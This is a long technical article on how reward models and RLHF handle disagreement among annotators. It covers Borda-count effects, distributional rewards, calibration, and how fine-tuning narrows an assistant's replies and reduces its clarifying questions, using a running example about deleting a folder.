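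Developers can also have a language model judge answers against written principles, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is an early example. With this method, the people who write the principles matter more than any annotator. In the PRISM experiment, GPT-4o gave the same pair of answers opposite labels depending on whether its instruction favoured traditional or secular values, and the original participants' choices had no effect.

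Principles do not remove the rating model's own prior, though. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge agreed with them 85.8% of the time on the first scale and 78.3% on the second, so some labels reflected GPT-4o's reading of the principle instead of theirs. The rater's prior has more influence when the principle is vague. A rater that is 99% sure people want deletion will approve it almost every time if the principle is to prefer the answer that does what the user wants. If the principle is to prefer a question before any irreversible step, the rater doesn't need to estimate what users want. That principle relies on a judgement about risk instead of one about people, and whoever writes it has to defend that judgement.

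### The world, the users or an ideal

If a developer could choose the population freely, one option would be to match the people who use the product. This is the right target for predicting what the next user means, as the log-loss argument showed for the firm where 60% of staff want deletion. But past decisions partly determine who the current users are. Ouyang and colleagues stress that OpenAI's customers did not represent all potential users, let alone everyone the models affect. If an assistant serves some people badly and they leave, the next round of data will contain even fewer of them.

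Matching the world's population avoids this and includes people who are affected without typing a request, such as colleagues who share the folder. But most of the world has no view on what this firm's staff mean by "clean up", and averaging over everyone makes the prediction for any particular user worse. It also includes opinions few developers would want to reproduce. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example, and warn against using their score as a target to maximise.

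The third option is a considered ideal, meaning what people would want if they were informed and had thought it over, or what they should get under a set of principles. This leaves out the mistakes and prejudices that recorded choices preserve. But no data set of reflective preferences exists to test it against, so in practice somebody's draft of the ideal takes its place. It is also a poor predictor of what users actually want, because users who want their files deleted usually want that whether or not they have reflected on it.

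Much of the disagreement comes from using one distribution to answer both factual and moral questions. How many users want deletion is a factual question, and surveys or calibration tests can show that an answer is wrong. How much the 10% who would lose files should count, and whether the colleagues count at all, are moral questions. In the folder example, the answers to these belong in the payoffs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. That is a reasonable moral position, but weighting the labels this way also changes the factual estimate, as in the earlier example of reweighted training.

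Separating the two would require a model that stores its estimate of users apart from the weights it gives them, but a reward model outputs only one number. Under the original payoffs, however, overestimating how much users agree does far more harm than underestimating it. If 99.5% of a product's users want deletion, an assistant that assumes 90% asks needlessly and loses 0.055 per request compared with deleting. If 90% want deletion and the assistant assumes 99.5%, it deletes without asking and loses 0.80 per request compared with asking. Under these payoffs, a developer unsure which population her users resemble would do better to assume the more divided one.

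## Whether reward models know when people disagree

A reward model that outputs one number per answer can predict vote shares exactly and still omit what an assistant needs to decide whether to ask what someone wants. Suppose two populations vote on whether a machine should take an action or leave things alone. In the first, everyone values the action at +0.41 but votes noisily, choosing it 60% of the time. In the second, 60% of people value it at +2, the other 40% value it at −2, and everyone votes for what they prefer. Both populations vote 60 to 40 for the action, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it the same score in each, ln 1.5 (about 0.41) above leaving things alone. That score is also close to the action's average value, which is 0.41 in the first population and 0.40 in the second.

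The incentive to defer, Δ, differs between the two populations. With a rational person at the switch, it is again the smaller of the expected gain and the expected loss. In the first population the action harms nobody, so the expected loss and Δ are both zero. In the second the expected gain is 1.2 and the expected loss is 0.8, so Δ is 0.8, twice the action's average value. Accurate preference probabilities therefore don't provide the spread that the off-switch game needs. If people in the first population were as unreliable at the switch as when voting, Δ would be −0.16, and the machine would do better not to ask.

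*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) writes the two sources of disagreement as separate terms. Each annotator i has a fixed utility uᵢ for each answer, and every judgement adds random noise of size τ. The share of people who choose A over B is then the average, over all annotators, of

1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)) / τ))

People with similar preferences and a large τ can produce the same average vote as people with divided preferences and a small τ. Ordinary reward modelling pools the votes and fits one score to them, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

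Asking the same people twice would help tell the two populations apart. In the first, 52% would repeat their answer (0.6² + 0.4²), and in the second everyone would. Two different people agree 52% of the time in both populations, so adding annotators does not help unless some of them judge the same comparison twice. Even consistent answers may not express a real preference, since an annotator who always picks the longer reply would also be consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to responses that reflect no preference. It adds that the field has no tools yet for telling where a given annotation falls in this range.

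Researchers have often decided in advance whether disagreement is noise or a real difference between people. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), classic models such as Dawid and Skene's (1979) estimate a single correct label from noisy annotations, whereas newer work treats disagreement as legitimate and predicts the whole distribution of judgments. The classic approach suits people who share a view but label inconsistently, and the newer one suits people whose views differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined real cases by hand, starting with 100 contested comparisons from each of two data sets. Annotators disagreed about length, layout, personal taste and whether or how an assistant should refuse. These look like lasting differences, but one vote per person on each comparison does not show whether someone who chose the shorter answer would do so again.

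### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what a reward model learns from such votes. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, including the annotator's identity, instructions and random errors. They prove that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers rank those answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

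The folder example shows how this works. The payoffs below are the original ones, including the 0.1 that a question costs everyone.

| Reply | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | +1 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ask first | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Deletion wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the other replies. Asking beats leaving the folder alone 90% of the time but beats deletion only 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. The reward model therefore ranks deletion first, although asking has a much higher average value. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's value for an answer with its rank among the alternatives. Users who need their files rank deletion last whether their loss from it is 9 or only 0.5.

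If they lost only 0.5, deletion would have an average value of 0.85 and would beat asking, but every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. In their example, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs. They add that giving extreme preferences more weight could also be dangerous.

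The ranking also depends on which alternatives annotators see. Suppose the comparisons include nine more replies, such as moving half the files to another disk. Everyone prefers asking to these replies, but the 90% like them less than deletion and the 10% like them more. Asking's Borda count rises to 0.91 while deletion's stays at 0.90, so asking comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wants deletion to win could rank asking below doing nothing.

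Another theorem shows that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. The folder request doesn't meet this condition because people disagree far more about deletion than about asking a question.

### Distributions instead of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that

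P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal probability. The other version assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. The spread represents hidden context and does not shrink to zero as the data grow, unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty about a score.

For the two populations at the start of this section, the formula determines only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, which is 0.25. If doing nothing has a score of 0 and the mean for the action is 0.4, the standard deviation must be 1.58. The off-switch formula for a normal belief then gives Δ = 0.45 for both populations, but the correct values are 0 and 0.8. Comparisons with more answers would tell us more about the spread but not necessarily about its cause, because annotators may also make more errors on answers that are hard to judge. In a simulation, Siththaranjan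 and colleagues made the utility of some options either high or zero, each with probability one half. Their method correctly gave those options a wide spread, and they note that such a spread could represent irrationality or a missing variable.

The HH data set mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't show which one the annotator was judging. The researchers also tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, by checking whether the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They then tried a risk-averse rule that scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution instead of the mean.

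| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both sets of labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both sets | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, both sets | 32.1% | 66.2% |
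| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked answers by mean score, and better only with the risk-averse rule. The researchers scored existing pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot on the new rewards. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for both together, so the method did detect the mixture. The researchers knew that the hidden context here was a real difference in the question being asked. They could not tell whether the unexplained 0.11 in the helpfulness data was noise or differences between people.

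Risk aversion can also fail to produce deference. Under the folder payoffs, the 1st percentile is −9 for deletion, −0.1 for asking and 0 for leaving the folder alone. The risk-averse rule would therefore ignore the request and gain nothing, even though asking has an average value of 0.8.

A separate distribution for each answer also doesn't show which users dislike which answers. Suppose an assistant takes two actions, and 10% of users object to each. The distributions are the same whether the same 10% object to both actions or a different 10% object to each. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* and note that it matters for sequences of actions but not for a single answer. It also matters when an assistant learns from a user's past requests, as in the earlier example of a user who refuses deletion once.

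Their alternative is to learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which could describe one group. The algorithm shuffles the recorded comparisons and goes through them in turn, keeping only the candidate functions that agree with each one, until one candidate is left. It skips any comparison that no remaining candidate gets right. Repeating this with new orders produces a varied set, and the algorithm makes small random changes to that set before selecting again. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is among those the method looks for, but they assume the votes contain no noise. With noisy votes, an accidental choice early in the order could favour a function that describes no group.

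### Calibration when there is no right answer

Developers often check a model's probabilities with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of predictions that were correct. In tasks that people judge, "correct" usually means matching the majority's label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority label is unsound when people disagree.

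Suppose 90% of people give the same answer to each of many questions, and the model always picks that answer. Scored against the majority answer, the model is always right, so its calibration error is zero if its confidence is 100% and 0.10 if its confidence is 90%, the true level of agreement. Calibration error measured this way therefore favors a model whose prior is too confident.

Scoring against individual annotators' labels instead removes this fault but leaves another. A model can be calibrated on average without knowing which questions divide people, like the earlier one that predicted 75% for both kinds of office. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with people question by question, using the frequency of each answer, the ranking of the answers and the entropy, which is highest when people split evenly. Other researchers use related measures:

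- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If the model predicts 99/1 and people split 90/10, it is 0.09.
- The Brier score adds up the squared differences instead, so large errors count for more.
- The log score is the log loss from the earlier folder calculation.
- Variance correlation measures whether a model's uncertainty rises and falls with people's disagreement across questions. A model that predicts 10% when the truth is 90% can score perfectly, because both have the same variance, so researchers combine it with one of the other measures.

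All of these measures compare shares of votes, so a model that reproduced the votes exactly would score perfectly on every one, even if it gave the same answer for both of the populations described earlier.

### How well models predict disagreement

Ratings contain more information than votes because they show how much people like an answer. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 569,000 examples with ratings for 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The model produces scores by diffusion, a method best known from image generators, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. It ran this process 32 times for each answer, and the resulting 32 scores can form a distribution of any shape, including one with two separate peaks.

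The researchers compared these scores with repeated human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. For 43% of answers, the highest and lowest helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart. To make the model's distribution match people's ratings, probability would have to move 0.80 points on average, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer. For correctness, the model was also closer by this measure (0.85 against 1.02), but the baseline was slightly closer on two others.

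The model's scores also formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed. This happened in 63% of the cases that received both low and high human ratings, compared with 38% of the cases in which the human ratings differed by at most one point. Wang and colleagues interpret the clusters in the human ratings as evidence of structured disagreement, though a few careless ratings could also create clusters. The study did not track whether the same people disagreed across different answers.

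The spread was more useful for deciding when to abstain than for choosing an answer. On a benchmark of helpfulness comparisons, the model was correct 80.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when it skipped the 30% of comparisons about which it was least certain. This gain does not by itself show that the distribution adds information, because an ordinary model can also skip comparisons with small differences in score. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each mean score improved the results by less than half a percentage point.

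Language models can also estimate disagreement directly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters to predict how many annotators would choose each label in tasks covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They tested 60 set-ups, which differed in model size, type of reasoning, whether the prompt included examples, and whether the model stated a percentage or answered ten times.

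Models that stated a percentage predicted the distribution better in more than 90% of matched comparisons. On contested items, models trained to reason about problems with checkable answers came closer to the human distribution than conventional chat models in only 18% of comparisons. In 85% of a sample of their reasoning, these models assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, which amounts to treating human disagreement as error.

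Results for chatbot preferences were weak, with a best variance correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.46 for hate speech. On the most contested comparisons, the best language-model set-up was off by 0.18 on average when estimating the share of votes. Ni and colleagues had selected these items to have a minority share between a third and a half, so a model that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 0.17, and by 0.10 on a three-to-two split. Two smaller models fine-tuned on human labels were off by 0.09 and 0.11, about as good as always answering "50%". Newer language models may do better.

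The researchers tried to reduce noise by requiring at least two dissenting annotators for these contested items. This excludes items where the only dissent is a single careless vote, but the two populations at the start of this section would meet the requirement equally often, since both produce a three-to-two split 58% of the time when five annotators vote.

### Calibrating afterwards or within groups

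A model whose main fault is overconfidence may not need retraining. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested this on comments that five annotators had rated as mild, moderate or severe bullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of 9,553 comments. The researchers applied corrections one at a time to a classifier trained on majority labels and measured how far its predictions were from the annotators' actual split.

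| Step | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| Divide all scores by one fitted number | 0.182 |
| Apply a richer correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| Apply a 12-parameter correction fitted to the annotators' split | 0.144 |
| Also retrain on the annotators' split | 0.137 |
| Estimated limit with five annotators | 0.069 |

The limit is above zero because five people are only a sample, so even a perfect model of how everyone would vote could not predict those five votes exactly. Dividing the scores by one number, known as temperature scaling, closed half the gap to this limit without any information about how individual annotators voted. It closed 63% of the gap on a data set about irony and 27% on one about abusive messages to chatbots. Retraining added only 3 to 5 percentage points. These were small classifiers rather than reward models,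 but the correction would be easy to try on a reward model's scores.

The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which comments people would disagree about. Given a random contested comment and a random uncontested one, the model was more uncertain about the contested one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and calibration did not change this. This matters more for deference than the overall improvement does, because an assistant has to decide which requests to ask about. In another test, the researchers sent the 30% of comments that the model was least sure about to human moderators. Also using the annotators' actual disagreement barely improved the choice of comments. But this test counted the majority label as correct, so finding comments on which a minority had good reason to object earned no credit.

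Bisharat and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subject matter because the annotators had a rubric with examples. The data do not include the annotators' identities, so nobody can check whether an annotator who chose "severe" once tends to choose it again. The irony data set records gender. Men and women called nearly the same share of texts ironic, but their majorities differed on 26% of items. Some of this difference could be chance if there were few annotators per item. Predicting the full distribution improved the fit for both groups, but the gap between them stayed the same because the model makes the same prediction for both.

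Parappan and Henao's calibration method comes closest to separating noise from lasting differences. It adjusts the score for the group of values behind a judgement, then divides the difference between two scores by a number specific to that group. A shift in the scores represents a difference in values, and a larger divisor means noisier choices. They tested the method on HH, with labels that linked each comparison to human values. Within each group, they fitted a line to predicted and actual frequencies. The slope is 1 for a calibrated model, below 1 for an overconfident one and above 1 for an underconfident one. Without the groups, the slope averaged 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between groups. With them, it averaged 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and accuracy rose from 61% to 64%.

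But the method groups judgements rather than people, and does not assume that anyone stays in one group. If two kinds of people within a group want opposite things, the model will treat their disagreement as noise and raise the divisor. HH does not link comparisons to annotators, so no one could detect this from the data. None of the four recent studies separates noise from lasting differences between people.

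An assistant can still take the ambiguity into account. If it considers the two populations at the start of this section equally likely, and the person at the switch is rational, its Δ is 0.4. If people in the first population are as unreliable at the switch as they are when they vote, Δ is still 0.32. Asking is worthwhile if it lowers utility by less than Δ, even though the assistant does not know whether the 40% who voted against the action made a mistake or meant it.

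## How preference fine-tuning narrows the readings of a request

Suppose a reward model exactly records the annotators' split on the folder request, with nine in ten preferring deletion. An assistant tuned on its scores can still delete files for almost everyone. Even with a perfect optimiser, this would happen because of how fine-tuning combines the reward with the starting model.

### Counting the majority twice

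Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to a request, r(y) the reward for that reply, and b the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. RLHF looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − b × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Now define a candidate π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of this candidate gives

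b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is π*. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. Christian and colleagues used the same formula to compare Llama with Gemma, with β in place of 1/b.

In the folder example, the starting model deletes the folder nine times as often as it leaves it alone, because nine in ten people in its training text wanted deletion. The annotators also prefer deletion nine to one, which again gives deletion a reward lead of ln 9. After tuning, the odds of deletion are 9 × exp(ln 9 / b) = 9^(1 + 1/b).

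| Penalty strength b | Odds of deleting | Chance of leaving the folder alone |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no tuning | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 27 to 1 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 729 to 1 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | 31 billion to 1 | practically zero |

The annotators' votes give no new evidence about this user, because they measure the same population split that the starting model had already learned. With b at 1, the formula is Bayes' rule with those votes treated as new evidence favouring deletion by nine to one, so the majority counts twice, and with b at 0.5 it counts three times.

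Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the tuned model practically disregards minority preferences. They stress that a perfect reward model would not prevent it. Without any penalty, even a 51 to 49 split among annotators would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time.

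The penalty can also preserve a starting model's mistake. If the starting model deletes the folder 99 times in 100, but nine annotators in ten prefer the reply that leaves it alone, the tuned model still deletes it 92% of the time with b at 1. Lowering b to 0.32 would bring the model close to the annotators' split, but it would also raise the odds in the earlier case to more than 8,000 to 1, so no single value of b suits both requests.

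Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies to each prompt and computed how the starting model's probability divided between them. One reply often had nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this imbalance, because every extra word multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one. Their measurement compares particular wordings. If a model reads a request as a wish for deletion, it can express that reading in many different replies, and the reading's probability is the sum of theirs. Lopsided odds between two wordings therefore do not show that a reading has disappeared.

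Developers often stop training before the model reaches π*, which preserves more of the starting model's variety. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias but point out that training still moves the model towards a biased target.

### Matching the votes

Their remedy is to change the penalty so that the ideal model reproduces the vote shares implied by the reward model:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

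The derivation starts with the penalty as an unknown function R of a reply's own probability π, and solves for the R that makes the tuned odds between replies match the reward model's preference odds. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero and differentiating again gives πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0. The solution is R = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π over replies is the entropy, so this method rewards variety instead of closeness to the starting model. In the folder example, the starting model's odds drop out and the tuned odds are 9 to 1.

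But the starting model also encodes which strings of words are sensible text. When Xiao and colleagues removed the penalty that preserved this information, a small model called OPT-1.3B wrote gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure that is low for natural text, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. They therefore used the new penalty only for replies that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and the old one for the rest.

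This compromise reduced the average divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, which is still far from zero in both cases. With b at 0.1, the Llama model's answers also grew from 131 tokens to more than 200, but they were no more varied than after ordinary RLHF (entropy of 0.82 to 0.90, against 0.92).

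Matching would not solve the folder problem either. A matched assistant deletes files for a random 90% of users and leaves the folder alone for the rest, regardless of what each user wants. It does the wrong thing for 18% of users (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), whereas an assistant that always deletes is wrong for 10%. Under the original payoffs, both average 0, while an assistant that always asks averages 0.8.

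### Why a question loses to an answer

Fine-tuning can also make the assistant less likely to ask. Suppose the starting model asks and deletes equally often, for an average value of 0.4, and annotators compare these two replies. If they judge by their own wishes, they prefer deletion in nine comparisons out of ten, as in the Borda count, so its reward is ln 9 higher. When b is 1, the tuned model deletes nine times as often as it asks, and the average value falls to 0.08. When b is 0.5, it deletes 81 times as often, and the average value falls to about 0.01.

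Rating single replies makes this narrowing worse. An annotator comparing a finished task with a clarifying question can see the delay the question causes but not its benefit, which comes only after the user replies. If annotators choose what they think a typical user wants, they will all choose deletion, and the ratings then put no upper limit on the fitted gap between the rewards.

Showing annotators the whole conversation would reveal the benefit, but nine in ten users would still prefer deletion, and comparisons don't record how much the tenth user loses. This argument rests on assumed payoffs, not an experiment, but its premise is plausible. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) note in *HumanAgencyBench* that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful answer in one turn.

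### Replies, readings and questions

"Narrowing" can refer to at least three changes in an assistant, and studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another:

- Its replies may vary less. To test this, send the same request many times and count the different replies.
- It may assign less probability to readings that a minority of users intend. This is a change in the implicit prior, and testing it requires the model's estimates as well as its replies.
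- It may ask fewer clarifying questions.

These changes can occur separately. An assistant may estimate that 90% of users want deletion and still delete every time, just as a weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain will advise everyone to take an umbrella. An assistant that always asks users what they want gives the same reply every time, yet it serves the folder's users best.

### Less varied replies

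The most common kind of evidence is that replies vary less after preference fine-tuning. In slides on an early study, Kirk and Mediratta compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF. They measured how much the replies differed in wording, topic and logical content, both for one prompt and across prompts. The RLHF models produced less varied replies but generalised better to new inputs.

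Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether the participants a model simulates vary in the way that people do. They used five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with one model in each pair preference fine-tuned and the other not. Each model simulated 150 participants, who each chose a colour for 199 words, twice. Repeating the choices separates a participant's own inconsistency from differences between participants.

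On their scale, the human population scored 15.82 for such differences, far above any model. Preference fine-tuning lowered the models' scores by about 0.5, so it accounts for only a small part of the gap between models and people. In a second task, models judged, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference fine-tuning lowered it by 0.08 on average in models.

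Newer models also tend to give similar answers each time they receive the same request. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They converted the answers into numerical vectors and measured their similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That comparison helps readers interpret the scale, but it doesn't show how similar people's answers to one request would be.

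Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river and sometimes to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, and they leave open whether the similarity comes from the pretraining data, preference fine-tuning, memorised text or training on other models' output.

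They also found that reward models' scores correlated less well with average human ratings when the 25 annotators disagreed about the answers, and when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations shrink when items are alike. But exponential tilting amplifies spurious gaps in reward. If a reward model scores one of two equally good replies 0.5 higher, then with b at 0.1 the tuned model will favour it by 148 to 1.

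### Less probability on the minority reading

The variety of replies alone can't show whether the estimates narrow as well. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, give the most detailed comparison of models before and after tuning. They asked models to sample from five stated distributions, such as a 70/30 choice, and measured the total variation distance between the target and 200 draws.

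| Model family | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The higher error seems to come from tuning, not simply from more training. A version of Qwen that had continued pretraining on code did slightly better than the original (an error of 0.17 against 0.20). Adding the weight changes from Qwen's instruction tuning in portions raised the error from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%.

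But preference fine-tuning cannot be the only cause, because Mistral's error more than doubled and its developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no RLHF. For OLMo 2, whose developers have released every stage, the error was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after direct preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The preference stage accounts for slightly under half of the increase, and supervised fine-tuning for most of the rest.

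The outputs of GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, could differ greatly from its estimates. When Jang and colleagues asked it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. For some targets, it favored the top answer so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would require a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of about 17, while the maximum is 2. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it answered 70/30, but this is a weak test of what the model has learned because the prompt had stated the figures.

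A better test used 100 questions from Pew Research surveys, with prompts that did not give the answer. When GPT-4o played 100 different people one at a time, its totals were 0.46 from the real results. When it was asked once for the distribution of answers, the error was 0.22. A simulated person can reasonably give the same reply every time, since real people are often consistent, but the totals should still match. Much of the information about minority opinions therefore remains after tuning but does not appear when the model answers in character. The error of 0.22 shows that the model's estimates are still far from exact.

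The few studies of ambiguous language do not separate a model's estimates of what a sentence means from its choice of reply. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 50 translations of each of several ambiguous Chinese sentences from pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. The pretrained models produced translations for several meanings, and most of the tuned ones settled on one. But the tuned models may still have recognized the other meanings and chosen the most likely one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models recovered only 13.9% to 22.5% of the valid readings on a benchmark of ambiguous requests. It did not test the corresponding pretrained models, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from tuning.

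### Fewer questions, or better ones

Some modern assistants do ask about missing information, so preference fine-tuning does not always suppress questions. Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models on 500 requests that lacked crucial information. One language model wrote the requests and another scored the responses, deducting points when, for example, a question missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. But four of the newest, GPT-5 with and without extended reasoning, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

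Developers tune all such assistants to follow instructions and please users, so the result suggests that the effect of fine-tuning on whether a model asks questions depends on what the developer rewards. The habit of asking can also be fragile. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the prompt, even a request to act as a helpful assistant. Every request in the test lacked information, so a model that asked about everything would also score well.

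Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, tested whether models ask for clarification when they are uncertain. In their game, a person describes one of three grids of coloured squares and the model must identify it. The researchers sampled five answers to each description and used the share that agreed as a measure of the model's confidence. They then told the model to ask whenever it was uncertain.

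| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | How often it asked | Original accuracy where it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | Never | – |

These figures come from about 480 rounds. GPT-5-mini asked mostly about descriptions it often got wrong, as a good listener would. The larger Qwen model asked about descriptions it understood as well as the others, although on the full data set of nearly 12,000 rounds its questions fell on somewhat harder cases (63% accuracy against 71%). One of the researchers then answered its 116 questions. Only 42% of them were relevant to the task, and the model's accuracy on those rounds fell slightly after the answers, from 78% to 74%. Counting questions therefore isn't enough, because a question helps only if it addresses an uncertainty that matters to the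 task and the model uses the answer.

An agent that shops online might report low confidence because many products look alike, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size. Asking the user would help only in the second case. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report its confidence in the next action separately from its doubt about the request, and ask the user a question when that doubt passes a threshold.

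One study tested five language models in a simulated shop and a simulated household, with half of the tasks missing details. In the household, the F1 score was 73% higher on average with a better prompt than with a single confidence score. F1 combines the share of incomplete tasks that prompted a question with the share of questions that were necessary. The models' weights stayed the same, so they already had some of the ability to notice an incomplete request.

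### Wanted narrowing and imperfect starting points

Other prompts also recover some of the variety that tuning removes. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and rephrased the questions for each simulated person, which cut the error on the Pew questions by 21%. In Murthy and colleagues' colour task, changing the prompt raised variety about three times as much as raising the temperature did. However, unrelated or scrambled sentences raised variety more than descriptions of a person did, so some of the recovered variety may be noise rather than real differences between people.

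Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning is not worth keeping. A pretrained model produces text of every kind, including text that ignores the request, and Xiao and colleagues' gibberish shows what happens when nothing restrains the variety of replies. When a request has one correct answer, any probability on other answers is error, and Xiao and colleagues do not ask models to match the votes in such cases. Narrowing is also right when it takes probability away from readings that nobody intends. If 99.9% of people who ask an assistant to "open the window" on a laptop mean a program window, an assistant that gives 10% of its probability to a glass window has the wrong prior.

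A model's prior can be wrong even before fine-tuning. In Jang and colleagues' tests, all three pretrained models failed on both of the uneven five-way distributions. In the Chinese study, even pretrained models gave no clear sign of uncertainty on some sentences that linguists would call ambiguous. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models on their knowledge of real-world distributions. All of them did poorly, and in every family the tuned version did as well as the pretrained one or better. Tuning may have helped these models state what they had learned, even as it reduced the variety of their replies. In the folder example, going back to the pretrained model would bring more varied replies, but the share that delete the files might still be far from 90%.

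## What follows when the prior is too confident

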